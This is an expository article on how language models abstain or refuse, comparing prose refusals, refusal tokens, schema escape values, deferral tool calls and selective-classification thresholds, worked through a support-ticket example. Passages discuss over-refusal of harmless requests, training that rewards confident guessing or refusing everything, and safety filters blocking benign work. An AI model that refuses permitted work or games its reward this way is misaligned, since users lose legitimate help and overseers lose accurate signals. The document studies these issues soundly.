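# Abstention tokens and verbal refusals: how the form of a refusal affects control, auditing and honesty

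## In what forms can a model decline a request?

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a request. Sometimes the model should not answer, because it lacks the information to answer well or because an answer could do harm. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on the subject, calls this abstention and defines it as the refusal to answer a query.

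In a verbal refusal, a model declines in ordinary prose, such as "I don't know" or "I can't help with that", which a person will usually understand. Often, however, the reply goes to another program that copies it into a database or acts on it, and a program needs something simpler to check than a sentence. In structured abstention, the model declines with a simpler signal, such as a special token or a fixed value in a form.

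*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), a benchmark for models that fill in forms, includes support tickets that give ordinary details (channel, length of the call, earlier contacts, priority, plan) but have only the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. The model has to report the customer's mood. A high priority and three earlier contacts make frustration a fair guess, but a database would store the guess as a fact about the customer.

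### How a model produces text

Models read and write in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. Anthropic says that a token averages about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token, usually by sampling from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Lecture slides from Stanford University show how to judge a sentence's sentiment by giving the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. The same method works for the ticket, except that "unknown" should also be a candidate.

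The probabilities come from training. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for a purpose, such as following instructions. Developers teach models to decline mostly during fine-tuning, by including examples in which the right reply is a refusal.

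Constrained decoding intervenes at the moment of picking. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the values each may take, usually in JSON, a text format that programs can parse. Before each pick, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply and sets the probability of all others to zero. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), training alone brought the company's model to 93% on its benchmark for complex schemas, and this masking took it to 100%. If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, and $A$ is the set of tokens that the format allows at that point, the software samples from

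$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A, \qquad p'(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose that each mood is a single token and that, for the ticket, the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.90, "frustrated" 0.06, "calm" 0.03 and "pleased" 0.01 (the numbers are invented). A schema that permits only the three moods rescales their probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program then receives "frustrated" six times in ten, in valid JSON that doesn't show the 0.90 probability of "unknown".

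### Reasons for declining

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for declining a request. In a safety refusal, the model declines because an answer would be unsafe, even if it could give one. In epistemic abstention, which the ticket calls for, the model declines because it has no sound basis for an answer, for example because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise.

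Wen and colleagues further divide the epistemic side into faults of the query and limits of the model's knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has no single answer because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" has no answer because no such novel exists. A user can fix the first question by specifying the film, but can't make the second answerable by rewording it. The paper's example for safety refusal is a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, which has an answer that the model should withhold.

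Wen and colleagues also write the decision as a formula. A designer scores the answerability of the query, $a(x)$, the model's confidence in its reply, $c(x,y)$, and how well the query and reply fit human values, $h(x,y)$, each from 0 to 1. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. Otherwise it abstains partially, and the designer decides how to combine the scores. In the ticket example, the question about the customer's mood has $a(x) = 0$, so the system abstains completely whatever the other scores are.

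Deferral means passing the request to a person or to another model. It is a decision about what happens next, and the reason for it can be either safety or missing evidence. The choice of receiver matters. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a set-up in which a request declined by a safety filter can run again on a different model, which helps when the filter has blocked harmless work. A different model would have no more information about the untranscribed call, so only someone who can listen to the recording could do better.

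### Forms of declining

The same decision about the ticket can reach the receiving program in quite different shapes.

| Form | What comes back for the ticket | What the program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "There is no transcript of this call, so I can't tell how the customer felt." | A string of text, which a phrase list, a second model or a person has to classify |
| Reserved token | `[refuse]`, then the same sentence | One known token in a known place, and its probability if the serving software passes it on |
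| Escape value | `{"customer_sentiment": "insufficient_evidence"}` | Valid JSON, with one value to compare |
| Tool call | `escalate_to_human(reason="no transcript")` | The name of a function and its arguments, ready to run |
| API status field | An empty reply, with a field outside the text that reads "refusal" | The same field in every response, whatever the text |

Prose refusals have the least fixed form of these. Wen and colleagues count five kinds, ranging from a flat statement that the model cannot assist to a cautious answer with a disclaimer. In between, the model may dispute the question or lay out several views without choosing one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also counts replies with no refusal phrase, where the reader has to infer that the model declined. A prose reply can also partly abstain and partly answer, as in "There is no transcript, but three earlier contacts suggest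 some frustration." A program would classify this reply as an abstention if it searched for "no transcript" and as an answer if it searched for "frustration".

A reserved token is one that developers add to a model's vocabulary for a single purpose. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put `[refuse]` before every refusal in the fine-tuning data and `[respond]` before every other reply, so that the model learns to begin with one or the other. The `[IDK]` token in *I Don't Know* (2024) represents a lack of knowledge and replaces a word within its reply that the model would probably get wrong.

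An escape value is a permitted entry that leaves a field unanswered. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, every field in a schema must be required, so a developer makes one optional by adding null to its permitted values. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a deployed system that turns conversations with patients into records, where each field holds either a value of the right type or the symbol ⊥, meaning "not filled". Null and ⊥ don't indicate why a field is unanswered, but Usman's `insufficient_evidence` does.

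Escape values let a model abstain on one field and answer the rest, so the program can store the ticket's plan and priority and leave the mood open. The schema's designer has to include them. If the list of moods has no escape value, the model has no valid way to decline. In Usman's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 responded to such a schema with JSON it designed itself, which had a status of `insufficient_data` and a reason. A program that expects `customer_sentiment` would still fail, but anyone who read the error log would learn why the model declined.

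An agent can decline with a tool call. Agents are models that act by calling functions a developer has described to them, for instance to search a database or update a record, and the developer can make declining one of those functions. When the program runs `escalate_to_human`, it puts the request in a person's queue, so the same call signals the refusal and hands the request over. The other forms leave the handover to whoever wrote the receiving program.

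### Who produces the signal

A signal that looks like the model's decision may come from a separate system. Many providers run classifiers that check the exchange for policy violations and can stop it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases: a classifier's intervention sets the status field, a failed check on the input returns an error code, and a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. A monitoring script that checks only the status field would therefore report no refusals on untranscribed tickets, even if the model declined every one of them.

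OpenAI instead uses a `refusal` field for the model's own refusals on safety grounds and a separate stop code for output that a content filter cut short. In both companies' documentation, these fields concern safety or policy, so an operator who wants a signal for missing evidence has to add one to the schema or the list of tools.

Classifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic notes that harmless cybersecurity work can trigger its filter for cyber harm. If a ticket's subject line mentioned malware, the program might receive a refusal unrelated to the missing transcript.

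With refusal tokens, the model and the operator share responsibility for a refusal. The model assigns a probability to `[refuse]`, and the operator sets the threshold above which the token appears. The same model can therefore decline a ticket for one customer of the software and answer an identical ticket for another, if their thresholds differ.

### How the two reasons relate inside the model

A model may begin its reply with "I can't" both when a request is dangerous and when a question is unanswerable. In 2026, several groups studied whether these two kinds of reply are also similar in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before producing its next token. Lim and colleagues tested three open models on three kinds of unanswerable question: questions about passages that lack the answer, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises. For each kind,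 they took the difference between the average activations for unanswerable and answerable questions as a direction in the space of activations. They then extracted the main component that the three directions share and compared it with a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.25 and 0.68, depending on the model.

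Strengthening each direction produced different refusals. One test question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (the answer is Cleopatra). With the abstention direction strengthened, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person, but with the safety direction strengthened, it replied that it could not provide information on that. Across the three models, 87% to 96% of valid replies in the abstention condition had an epistemic framing, and 96% to 100% in the safety condition had a safety framing.

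The two behaviours are still linked. Lim and colleagues found that changing a model along the abstention direction can also change how it handles harmful requests, even though they computed that direction using only harmless questions. They advise developers who modify one behaviour to audit the other.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reached a compatible conclusion using more closely matched prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and a form, such as a request for someone's phone number where the person is fictional in one version and real in another. They argue that the model first commits to refusing, through a mechanism common to both kinds of refusal, and that later layers specify the reason. The overlap is uneven. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from activations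 also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

Itai and colleagues found a common component across ambiguous, unknowable and harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven sets of refusals and found that the safety-related ones group together, apart from refusals over missing abilities or underspecified requests.

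Training can change abstention without disturbing safety refusal, however. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 models for ten steps on a single arithmetic problem with a missing number. The four-billion-parameter model then abstained correctly on 86% of unanswerable test questions, up from 47%. Safety refusal stayed intact because the change to the model was nearly independent of it. So the coupling that Lim and colleagues measured seems to depend on what one changes and how. Most of the models in these studies have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and it is unclear how far the findings apply to the largest systems.

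An interface that uses one signal for both reasons does not show which one applied. A bare `[refuse]` on the ticket could reflect the missing transcript or something in the ticket that resembled a harmful request. If the commitment to refuse comes partly from a shared mechanism, the token's probability may also mix the two reasons. This is an inference, since these interpretability studies did not measure reserved tokens. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each category of refusal, with safety as its own category.

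### Criteria for comparing the forms

Jain and colleagues compared refusal tokens with system prompts, activation steering and other methods on a list of properties, such as whether a method separates the reasons for refusing and whether operators can adjust it without retraining. They marked refusal tokens as having every property, which is not very surprising because they proposed the tokens and chose the properties. The list also omits what training might do to a model's use of the token. A fuller comparison needs five criteria: control, readability, calibration, information for the receiver and resistance to misuse.

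Control is how precisely an operator can raise or lower the rate of declining, preferably for one kind of request at a time and without retraining the model. Readability is how reliably a program or an auditor can tell that the model declined. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the tickets on which the model gives abstaining a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten should lack sufficient evidence. Information for the receiver is what the support agent learns from the refusal, which may be that a recording exists but hasn't been transcribed, or only that a field is empty. Resistance to misuse concerns the effects of training. A model that is rewarded too easily for declining may learn to mark clearly transcribed calls as `insufficient_evidence`, while one that is never rewarded for it may fill in "frustrated" every time.

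## When should a system abstain, and does it need a separate output to do so?

An escape value lets a model abstain, but the operator still has to decide when it should. Suppose the best guess for the untranscribed ticket, "frustrated", has a 0.6 chance of being right. That guess may be worth storing if the company only wants a rough monthly tally of moods, but probably not if it sends a refund to every frustrated customer.

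Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper by Chow, converts the cost of an error into a threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, state it for a scheme that scores a correct answer +1, a wrong answer $-\lambda$ and an abstention 0. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected score for giving it is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda.$$

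Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when this expression is positive, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$, 0.8 for $\lambda = 4$ and 0.9 for $\lambda = 9$. The guess "frustrated" therefore goes into the database if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct entry, but stays out if the penalty is four times the reward. With $\lambda = 0$ the threshold is 0, and guessing never lowers the score. Che and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues, who argue that much of the training and testing of language models scores answers this way and so rewards confident guessing.

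Suppose the model's best guesses on ten tickets have these chances of being right (the numbers are invented): 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40. For $\lambda = 4$, the model should answer the five tickets with chances above 0.8. On average, it will get 4.58 right and 0.42 wrong, for a score of $4.58 - 4 \times 0.42 = 2.90$.

| λ | Threshold | Tickets answered | Expected errors | Expected score | Expected score if it answers all ten |
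|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.52 | 4.96 | 4.66 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.42 | 2.90 | −3.35 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.15 | 1.50 | −16.70 |

When the penalty for errors is small, abstaining makes little difference, adding 0.3 points at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 9$, abstaining turns a large loss into a small gain. The model's knowledge is the same in every row, so it has no single correct rate of abstention.

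The rule works only if $p$ is the real chance of being right. If a model reports 0.9 on tickets that it gets right only 70% of the time, it will answer them at $\lambda = 4$ and lose half a point on each, on average. The rule is also meant for a model that has already been trained. Che and colleagues found that using the same scores as a training reward can push a model towards refusing everything.

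### Coverage and selective risk

Many operators could not assign a value to $\lambda$. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) give the example of a bank that scores loan applications. The bank may know how many difficult applications its staff can review, or how many mistakes it can tolerate, without knowing how much each mistake costs.

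Two quantities express these limits. Let $h$ be a classifier, and let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system answers input $x$ and 0 if it abstains. Coverage $\phi$ is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk $R$ is its average loss on those inputs:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi}.$$

If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, selective risk is the error rate on answered items. On the ten tickets, it is 26.7% at full coverage, 19% at 80%, 8.4% at 50% and 5% at 30%. A risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off. Risk falls with coverage here only because the model declines the tickets it is most likely to get wrong. If it chose at random which tickets to decline, its expected error rate would stay at 26.7% at every coverage. The curve therefore shows how well a system separates its likely errors from the rest.

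An operator can fix the coverage and minimize the risk, or fix the risk and maximize the coverage. To reach 80% coverage, the operator runs the model on held-out examples and sets the threshold so that the least confident fifth fall below it. This procedure uses only the order of the confidence scores, so squaring every score would change the threshold but not which tickets the model answers. But Chow's threshold is a probability, so it works only if the scores are calibrated.

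A system with an acceptable average can still abstain unevenly across classes. On seven datasets with two classes, one of them rare, Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods at a target coverage of 70%. For 11 of the methods, the rare class's share of the answered items was less than half its share of the full data. If few customers in the ticket queue are pleased, a database filled from the answered tickets might contain hardly any of them.

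### Thresholds, abstain outputs and rejectors

The simplest design adds nothing to the model, so it works with an existing classifier. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The system takes the largest probability as its confidence and abstains if that is below the threshold, which an operator can change at any time.

Other designs train the abstention along with the classes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, turn a problem with $m$ classes into one with $m+1$, where the additional class stands for abstaining. No training example belongs to that class, so the loss function has to teach its use. Liu and colleagues took theirs from betting on a horse race. The bettor divides a sum between the horses and a reserve. Money on the winning horse pays $o$ times the stake, money on the others is lost, and the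 reserve keeps its value. For an example with true class $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{m+1}}{o}\right),$$

where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the true class and $p_{m+1}$ its probability for abstaining. Higher odds encourage the model to bet. To see what the ideal bettor does, let $o = 2$ and let the likeliest class have a chance $q$ of being right, with $q$ above one half. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts $2q - 1$ on that class and holds $2(1-q)$ in reserve. So it reserves 0.8 when $q$ is 0.6, and 0.2 when $q$ is 0.9. The reserve shrinks steadily as $q$ grows, which means that a perfectly trained model would put these inputs in the same order by its abstain output as by its confidence. Any advantage of the additional class would have to come from how training goes in practice.

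SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv also introduced in 2019, uses a separate output instead of an additional class. Its selection head gives each input a score $k(x)$ between 0 and 1, and shares most of the network with the head that predicts the class. Training minimises

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(s(x),y)\,k(x)]}{\phi(k)} + \beta\,\max(0,\,c-\phi(k))^2\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(v(x),y)],$$

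where $s$ is the predicting head, $\phi(k)$ the average selection score and $c$ a target coverage. The fraction counts errors in proportion to the selection score, so the predicting head can concentrate on inputs that the system will answer. Without the squared penalty, the network could lower this part of the loss by accepting only a few easy inputs. The last part trains an auxiliary head, $v$, on all examples, which stops the shared layers from overfitting to the accepted ones. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the parts. Since $c$ appears in the loss, the designer has to choose a coverage before training.

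A third design has a rejector, a function that decides whether the classifier should answer or pass the input on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study the case in which a human expert receives whatever the classifier passes on. If an error by either costs the same and the expert's time is free, the system makes the fewest errors by deferring when

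$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \le P(M=Y \mid x),$$

where $M$ is the expert's answer. The threshold now varies from input to input. If a support agent who can play the recording identifies the mood correctly 95% of the time, the system should defer even a ticket on which the model has a 0.88 chance of being right. If the agent has only the same sparse notes and does worse than the model, the system should keep a ticket at 0.55. Chow's rule is the special case in which every deferral has the same cost. If that cost is $c$ and an error costs 1, the system answers when its confidence exceeds $1-c$, so $c = 0.2$ corresponds to $\lambda = 4$.

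Mozannar and Sontag put the classifier and the rejector into one network with $K+1$ outputs, one for each of $K$ classes and one, $\perp$, for deferring. Each training example needs the input, the true label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$. The loss is

$$L = -\log p_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp.$$

The first term is the usual loss for a classifier. The second applies only when the expert was right, and rewards the network for raising its deferral output. When the expert was wrong, the network learns only to predict the label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss gives the best deferral rule. For the untranscribed ticket, the three moods have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent is right 95% of the time. The ideal outputs are then 0.31, 0.15 and 0.05 for the moods and 0.49 for deferring. The system correctly defers because that output is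 the highest, but 0.49 is not an estimate of the agent's accuracy.

Mozannar and Sontag use a constructed example to show why training the classifier and rejector together can work better than estimating the model's and the expert's accuracy separately and comparing them. The data contain two groups, and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary. The expert is perfect on the larger group, where no straight line separates the classes. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither. One trained together with the rejector can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. The benefit comes from the classifier's limited capacity, and it requires a known expert whose strengths differ from the model's.

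The guarantee for the $K+1$ loss assumes that the classifier and rejector can be any functions, so it doesn't apply when they are restricted to a particular kind. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the loss and its early extensions lack a property called realizable H-consistency. This means that even if some permitted classifier and rejector would together make no errors, minimising the loss may fail to find them.

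### Does a trained abstain output beat a threshold?

In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng and colleagues trained networks with an abstain output, using methods such as Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet, then discarded that output and set a threshold on the ordinary class probabilities instead. The threshold gave lower error rates than the abstain output at the same coverage.

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on three collections of photographs in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*. The figures below are error rates, in per cent, on the images the networks answered. Both figures in each pair come from the same trained networks and differ only in the method used to choose which images to decline.

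| Training method | Images | Abstain output, 80% coverage | Threshold, 80% coverage | Abstain output, 50% coverage | Threshold, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Gamblers | CIFAR-100 | 17.40 | 12.49 | 13.54 | 4.40 |
| Deep Gamblers | ImageNet-100 | 19.08 | 11.81 | 18.85 | 6.17 |
| Deep Gamblers | Stanford Cars | 29.15 | 28.81 | 21.76 | 14.42 |
| SelectiveNet | CIFAR-100 | 14.41 | 12.25 | 10.38 | 4.18 |
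| SelectiveNet | ImageNet-100 | 11.42 | 11.25 | 5.51 | 4.51 |
| SelectiveNet | Stanford Cars | 28.43 | 28.35 | 15.53 | 15.43 |

The abstain output in Deep Gamblers worked poorly on ImageNet-100. Without abstaining, the networks got 20.78% of images wrong. When they used the abstain output to decline half of the images, they still got 18.85% of the rest wrong, so the output had learned almost nothing about which images were hard. The same networks' class probabilities did contain that information.

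The result is less clear for SelectiveNet. The threshold does much better on CIFAR-100, but on the other two datasets most of the gaps at high coverage are smaller than the variation between training runs. The selection head did slightly better at some coverages, for example on ImageNet-100 at 70% coverage (8.27% error against 8.45%).

Mishra and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so an independent test is useful. Pugnana and colleagues ran one on 44 datasets of images and tables. They divided each method's error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. On two-class problems at 70% coverage, the ratio was about 0.36 for a plain confidence threshold and 0.56 for Deep Gamblers, the worst of the 18 methods. Applying a confidence threshold to the average of several networks ranked first overall, but the top 8 to 14 methods, depending on the coverage and the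 type of problem, were statistically indistinguishable. The benchmark supports the threshold as a default that is hard to beat, but it is weaker evidence that every trained abstain output is worse.

Overfitting probably explains much of the failure. SelectiveNet's selection head learns from the errors that the network makes during training, and a large network may eventually make almost none on its training images. The head then has few examples of what a difficult input looks like. Mishra and colleagues' remedy is to add a term to the loss that penalises any gap between the selection score and the network's own confidence:

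$$\mu\left(k(x) - \big(\max_i p_i(x)\big)^{\gamma}\right)^2,$$

with $\mu$ and $\gamma$ as adjustable settings. On ImageNet-100 at 80% coverage, the resulting head had an error rate of 10.61%, against 11.41% for a threshold on the same networks. At 50% coverage the gap was wider, 3.25% against 5.60%. On CIFAR-100 the threshold was still better at 80% coverage. So a trained output can be useful, at least when its training ties it to the classifier's confidence.

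A reserved token such as `[refuse]` resembles the additional class in Deep Gamblers, since both take probability away from the model's ordinary outputs. By analogy, the token's probability may not predict errors any better than the model's confidence in its answer, and a developer who adds one for epistemic abstention should compare the two. The ticket's mood field allows a direct comparison because it has a short list of permitted values. The developer could decline either when `insufficient_evidence` has a high probability or when no mood has a high probability, and check which rule leaves fewer errors when both answer the same share of tickets.

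The analogy fails for safety refusals because low confidence can't be the signal for them. A model may be entirely confident of its instructions for picking a lock, so the decision to withhold them needs a signal trained on harm. The analogy is also weaker for free text, where a model can phrase one answer in many ways and no single probability represents its confidence in the content.

### Stopping partway through an answer

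A classifier decides once per input whether to abstain, but a language model that reasons through a problem may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends this choice to every token by adding an action, $\perp$, that ends the text immediately and gives a fixed reward $r_\perp$. A finished answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Adding $\lambda$ to each of Chow's scores and dividing by $1+\lambda$ puts them on the same scale, so $+1$, $-\lambda$ and 0 become 1, 0 and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. An operator with $\lambda = 4$ would therefore set $r_\perp$ to 0.8.

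After $t$ tokens of a response to prompt $x$, the value of continuing is the chance that the final answer will be correct,

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid x,\, y_{1:t}),$$

and the system stops at the first point where $V(x, y_{1:t}) < r_\perp$. This is Chow's rule, applied again after each token. With perfect knowledge of $V$, Davidov and colleagues prove, the rule earns at least as much on average as never abstaining, and at least as much as deciding from the prompt alone.

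The rule can still stop too early. For example, a solution might have a 0.75 chance of success, and its next step might reveal whether the approach works. With $r_\perp = 0.8$, the rule abstains immediately and earns 0.8. A system that waited one step would earn 1 if the approach worked and could still abstain for 0.8 if it didn't, for an average of 0.95. Davidov and colleagues' proof accounts for this loss, which disappears if solutions that fall below the threshold never recover. They prove the rule optimal only for a model that already gives the best possible answers.

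In practice, $V$ has to be estimated. Davidov and colleagues had each model solve many problems, marked the final answers right or wrong, and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict that mark from the model's activations at every token. The probe has about ten thousand parameters, which is negligible next to the billions in the models. It runs alongside the model and can end the text when its estimate drops too low. The program then receives a definite signal without the model having to generate an abstention token.

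The probe was tested on two small models from 2024, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (OlympiadBench). On the competition problems, Phi-3 was right only 16% of the time when it answered everything. At 10% coverage, the probe raised its accuracy on answered problems to 64%, while the best method that decided whether to abstain at a fixed point reached 34%. Qwen went from 43% to 91%, against 75% for the best alternative. On the school problems, where both models already scored close to 90%, accuracy reached 92% at 90% coverage and 99% at 10%. These gains require a large loss of coverage, since Phi-3 reached 64% by leaving nine in ten competition problems unanswered.

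Stopping early also saves computation, though less than declining before the first token. When the rule stopped 10% of responses, it saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as a probe that read only the prompt. When it stopped 90%, it saved 92% to 95% as many.

By choosing a threshold on held-out problems, operators could set the abstention rate on new problems to within 1.2 percentage points of their target on average. Setting $r_\perp$ directly from the penalty for an error was less reliable because the probe's estimates were not well calibrated.

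In the same experiments, Davidov and colleagues fine-tuned each model with one token for abstaining and another for answering, then used the tokens' probabilities to choose which problems to decline. Accuracy on the remaining problems was often close to that of a model that never abstained, and sometimes lower. This held whether they read the probabilities before the solution began or a fixed distance into it. A probe that read only the prompt did better, so the prompt contained a usable signal that the tokens' probabilities did not capture. The tokens were a baseline in a paper about another method, and more careful training might improve them. For these two models, though, a separate output for abstaining was not enough, because the tokens and the probe both provided one but only the probe reliably identified the problems the model would get wrong.

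## How does a refusal token work, and how much control does it give?

Davidov and colleagues needed their tokens to predict which problems a model would get wrong. The `[refuse]` token that Jain and colleagues first described in December 2024 has the easier task of predicting whether a request resembles those refused in the fine-tuning data. The operator decides how close the resemblance must be before the model declines.

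### From a training label to a threshold

Once every reply in the fine-tuning data begins with `[refuse]` or `[respond]`, training proceeds as usual. For a request $x$, a token $r$ and a reply $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log P(r \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, r).$$

The first term trains the decision, and the second trains the accompanying wording. Unlike the additional class in Deep Gamblers, `[refuse]` is the correct output in every training example of a refusal, so ordinary next-token prediction is enough to train it.

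Training pushes the probability of `[refuse]` towards the share of refusals among similar requests in the data. The probability therefore depends on which requests the developers chose to refuse and how many such examples they included. An operator would need to check its calibration separately before reading it as the chance that refusing is right.

When a new request arrives, the serving software looks at the probabilities for the first token of the reply. It writes `[refuse]` if that token's probability exceeds a threshold $T$ and `[respond]` if not, and the model continues from there. Suppose a support assistant receives these four requests (the probabilities are invented):

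| Request | Right reaction | Probability of `[refuse]` | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the customer's mood (call not transcribed) | Decline | 0.90 | Declines | Declines |
| Explain "the same fault as last time" (no earlier ticket attached) | Decline | 0.30 | Answers | Declines |
| Explain how to kill a frozen process | Answer | 0.35 | Answers | Declines |
| State the customer's plan (given on the ticket) | Answer | 0.02 | Answers | Answers |

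Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 corrects the second row but makes the third wrong. No single threshold works for all four rows, because the harmless question about a process has a higher probability of refusal than the unanswerable one about the fault.

A logit bias does a similar job. The logit is a token's raw score before the softmax, and adding $b$ to the logit of `[refuse]` multiplies its odds by $e^b$. If $p$ is the token's original probability and `[respond]` has the rest, the new probability is

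$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b}}{p\,e^{b} + 1 - p}.$$

If the software always picks the more likely token, a bias of $b$ is the same as a threshold of $1/(1+e^b)$, so $b = 1.39$ corresponds to $T = 0.2$. If it samples, the bias only changes the odds of a refusal. With $b = 1.39$, the assistant would decline the question about the frozen process 68% of the time. An operator may find this harder to explain to customers than a fixed rule.

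Choosing a threshold takes little compute. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which is about recognising refusals from the start of a reply, points out that a single pass through the model gives the refusal token's probability without generating the reply. An operator can run a few thousand held-out requests once, store the probabilities and use them to compare every possible threshold. The comparison is less reliable the more often the token fails to match the text that follows it.

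### One token for each reason

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tested it on CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that a model should not simply comply with. The test has 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 contrast examples to answer, which resemble the requests to refuse but are harmless or answerable, like the question about killing a process. Contrast examples also help in training, because without them a model could learn to predict `[refuse]` from the word "kill" alone and still fit its data.

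The main measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the model's refusals were right, and how many of the requests that called for refusal it refused. Adding the token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940. These scores look higher than they are, since almost three quarters of the test requests call for refusal. A model that refused everything would score

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1000}{2 \times 1000 + 379} = 0.841.$$

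The version with five tokens has one for each of CoCoNot's categories. Besides safety, these are incomplete requests, indeterminate requests with no definite answer, unsupported requests that exceed the model's abilities, and humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person. Each token can have its own threshold. In the invented example, suppose the 0.30 for the question about the fault is 0.27 for "incomplete" and 0.03 for "safety", while the 0.35 for the frozen process is nearly all "safety". With a threshold of 0.2 for "incomplete" and 0.5 for "safety", the assistant handles all four requests correctly.

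The measured gains were smaller but went in the same direction. Setting thresholds on two of the categories raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946, while the rate of wrongful refusals rose only from 0.116 to 0.119. If F1 counts refusals as the positive class, that is about 21 more correct refusals for one more wrongful one. Lowering the threshold of a single token for all categories instead raised the wrongful refusal rate from 0.133 to 0.228, or from about 50 of the 379 contrast requests to about 86. The comparison favours separate tokens, but the rates themselves do not predict how often a deployed model would wrongly refuse requests, because ordinary traffic would contain far fewer that look as suspicious as these.

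Jain and colleagues could not control the humanizing category in the same way, perhaps because refusals in this category are hard to tell from answers. A model asked about its childhood may reply that it is a language model and never had one, which declines to play along but also answers the question truthfully. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, found a similar problem with questions about a model's own instructions. A phrase-matching classifier counted all the replies from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, as refusals, but a judging model classed 65% as refusals and 35% as deflections. If people or programs can't agree on which replies are refusals, a token trained on their labels will not cleanly separate refusals from other replies.

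### Does the text follow the token?

Writing `[refuse]` makes a model very likely to refuse, because refusals followed the token in training, but it doesn't force a refusal. Of 1,048 outputs that began with `[refuse]`, 29 (2.8%) were judged to be answers. Mismatches were more common after `[respond]`, where 46 of 323 outputs (14.2%) were refusals.

The two kinds of mismatch nearly cancel in the totals. Counting tokens gives 1,048 refusals, and judging the text gives 1,065. That difference is small enough for an operator who only wants a monthly refusal rate. But a program that stores each reply according to its token would mislabel 75 of 1,371 replies, about one in 18, and would file 46 refusals as answers. The judge may have misclassified some of these replies, particularly those that decline one part of a request and answer the rest.

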